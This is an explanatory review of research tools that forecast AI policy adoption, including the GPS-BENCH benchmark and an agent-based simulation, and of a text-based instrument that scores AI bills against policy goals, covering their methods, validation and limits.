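*GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models predict what happens to AI policies. The researchers collected 1,233 laws, rules and other policy documents, and human annotators coded 679 cases to score predictions against. The models predict whether a measure will pass, whom it will affect, and whether it will help or harm them. In predicting passage, a model that saw a bill and the events leading up to it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.89, where guessing would get 0.5. A forecast based only on the jurisdiction did nearly as well, at 0.86.

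The proposals are ranked by an earlier system, which Le and colleagues describe in an appendix. Language models play politicians, voters, companies and security agencies, each with its own incentives, and another model, playing the government, estimates the chance of adoption. The researchers tested the system on 48 real decisions from 2023 to 2025 and counted 37 predictions as correct. For measures that had passed only in part or were still pending, they accepted any forecast between 0.25 and 0.75, which is generous. Because the models might have memorized famous outcomes, the researchers also tested eight fictional cases, and the system got all of them right.

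The system then multiplies the chance of adoption by a hand-coded score of 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2 for how well the measure would work.

| Measure | Chance of adoption | Effectiveness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI voices in robocalls | 0.82 | 0.8 | 0.66 |
| Disclosure of deepfakes in election advertising | 0.72 | 0.8 | 0.58 |
| Audits for discrimination | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| Voluntary commitments | 0.85 | 0.2 | 0.17 |
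| Licence for frontier models | 0.08 | 0.8 | 0.06 |

Multiplying the scores is a trade-off rule, but it leaves out how much each aim matters. The robocall ban and the licence both score 0.8 because each would do its job well, so the product gives stopping scam calls the same weight as preventing a catastrophe. Anyone who thinks the licence's aim is more than about ten times as important as the ban's should rank the licence first. The product also leaves out the downsides of a failed attempt.

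Le and colleagues also gave the system 15 decision sets, each with a goal and three possible measures. To choose among them, it multiplies three hand-coded scores, for public salience, implementation and risk reduction. The researchers compared its choices with those of five language models, each told to judge as an economist, a lawyer or a specialist in security, safety or politics. The five disagreed among themselves on ten sets, but the system matched their most common choice on 14 of the 15. The exception was medical AI, where the panel favoured costly approval before sale. In one of the matching sets, the system preferred making compute providers check their customers' identities to a hard licence or voluntary commitments.

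Le and colleagues say they have not run the study with human experts that would show whether the system's choices are sensible. Agreement between language models is weak evidence, since they may share the same mistakes. The researchers did check whether the rule for combining scores mattered. Judging each measure by its weakest score gave the same winner in all 15 sets, and adding the scores gave the same winner in 12.

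The forecasts for licensing show how quickly a ranking can go out of date. The system puts the chance of a frontier licence at 8 per cent in ordinary conditions, 82 per cent after an AI-enabled attack on a power grid, and 72 per cent during high unemployment that people blame on AI. Le and colleagues treat these as scenarios, and the exact figures deserve little trust. But if the coalition used 0.08, the expected value of licensing would fall to 2.3, below voluntary commitments. At 0.82 it would be 32.6, higher than compute controls even if they were certain to succeed. A coalition that expects such a crisis has a reason to draft a licensing bill now, even if it puts most of its effort into something else.

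Redesigning a proposal can also raise its score. In a sample policy brief, the system's score for the licence rises from 0.03 to 0.19 when the proposal phases it in over three years and supports displaced workers.

### The evaluation instrument

The tool that Carvão and colleagues built analyses the text of a proposal and does not forecast whether it will pass. For expert input, the researchers interviewed 24 specialists from government, universities, think tanks and business for about half an hour each, and 16 people, some of them also interviewees, answered an online survey. Participants commented on five policy goals (safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, competition, and industrial policy) and on the components of each. They found the numerical weights too abstract to criticise, so the researchers set the weights themselves, using the participants' comments and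 an analysis of existing policies.

The software cuts a bill into overlapping passages of 200 words and uses a language model to represent the meaning of each passage as a list of numbers. It compares these with definitions of 31 components, such as testing requirements or export controls. The bill's score for each component comes from the closest passage, and a weighted sum of these scores gives a score for each goal. In the safety score, testing has a weight of 25 per cent and whistleblower protection 10 per cent, so a gain of 50 points on whistleblower protection makes up for a loss of 20 on testing. The software doesn't combine the scores for the five goals and only plots them on a chart.

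These scores measure what a bill discusses. The method cannot distinguish a section that requires safety tests from one that exempts companies from them, because both use much the same words. The FRONTIER Act and the Anthropic draft might well get similar safety scores, because they cover much the same subjects, and their main difference is over who can halt a model. The coalition therefore can't use the scores as its figures for value or chance of success, and Carvão and colleagues do not claim to measure effectiveness or desirability.

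As a check, the researchers scored 91 existing policies, and 73 scored highest on the goal they had been filed under. This was not an independent test, because the same policies had helped shape the scoring criteria. The 20 safety policies also scored slightly higher on average on national security (54.7) than on safety (53.3). In a separate test, the researchers' method sorted 883 American documents by main goal in roughly the same proportions as two commercial language models did, except that the models divided safety and national security differently. Similar proportions do not show that the methods agreed about individual documents.

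Carvão and colleagues found that commercial models tended to detect a bill's main theme and miss the rest. For the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law, Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave 100 for competition and 2.5 for industrial policy, while the instrument gave 50 and 39. The prototype on the project's website nevertheless scores bills with commercial models, so its scores don't come from the method that the researchers tested.
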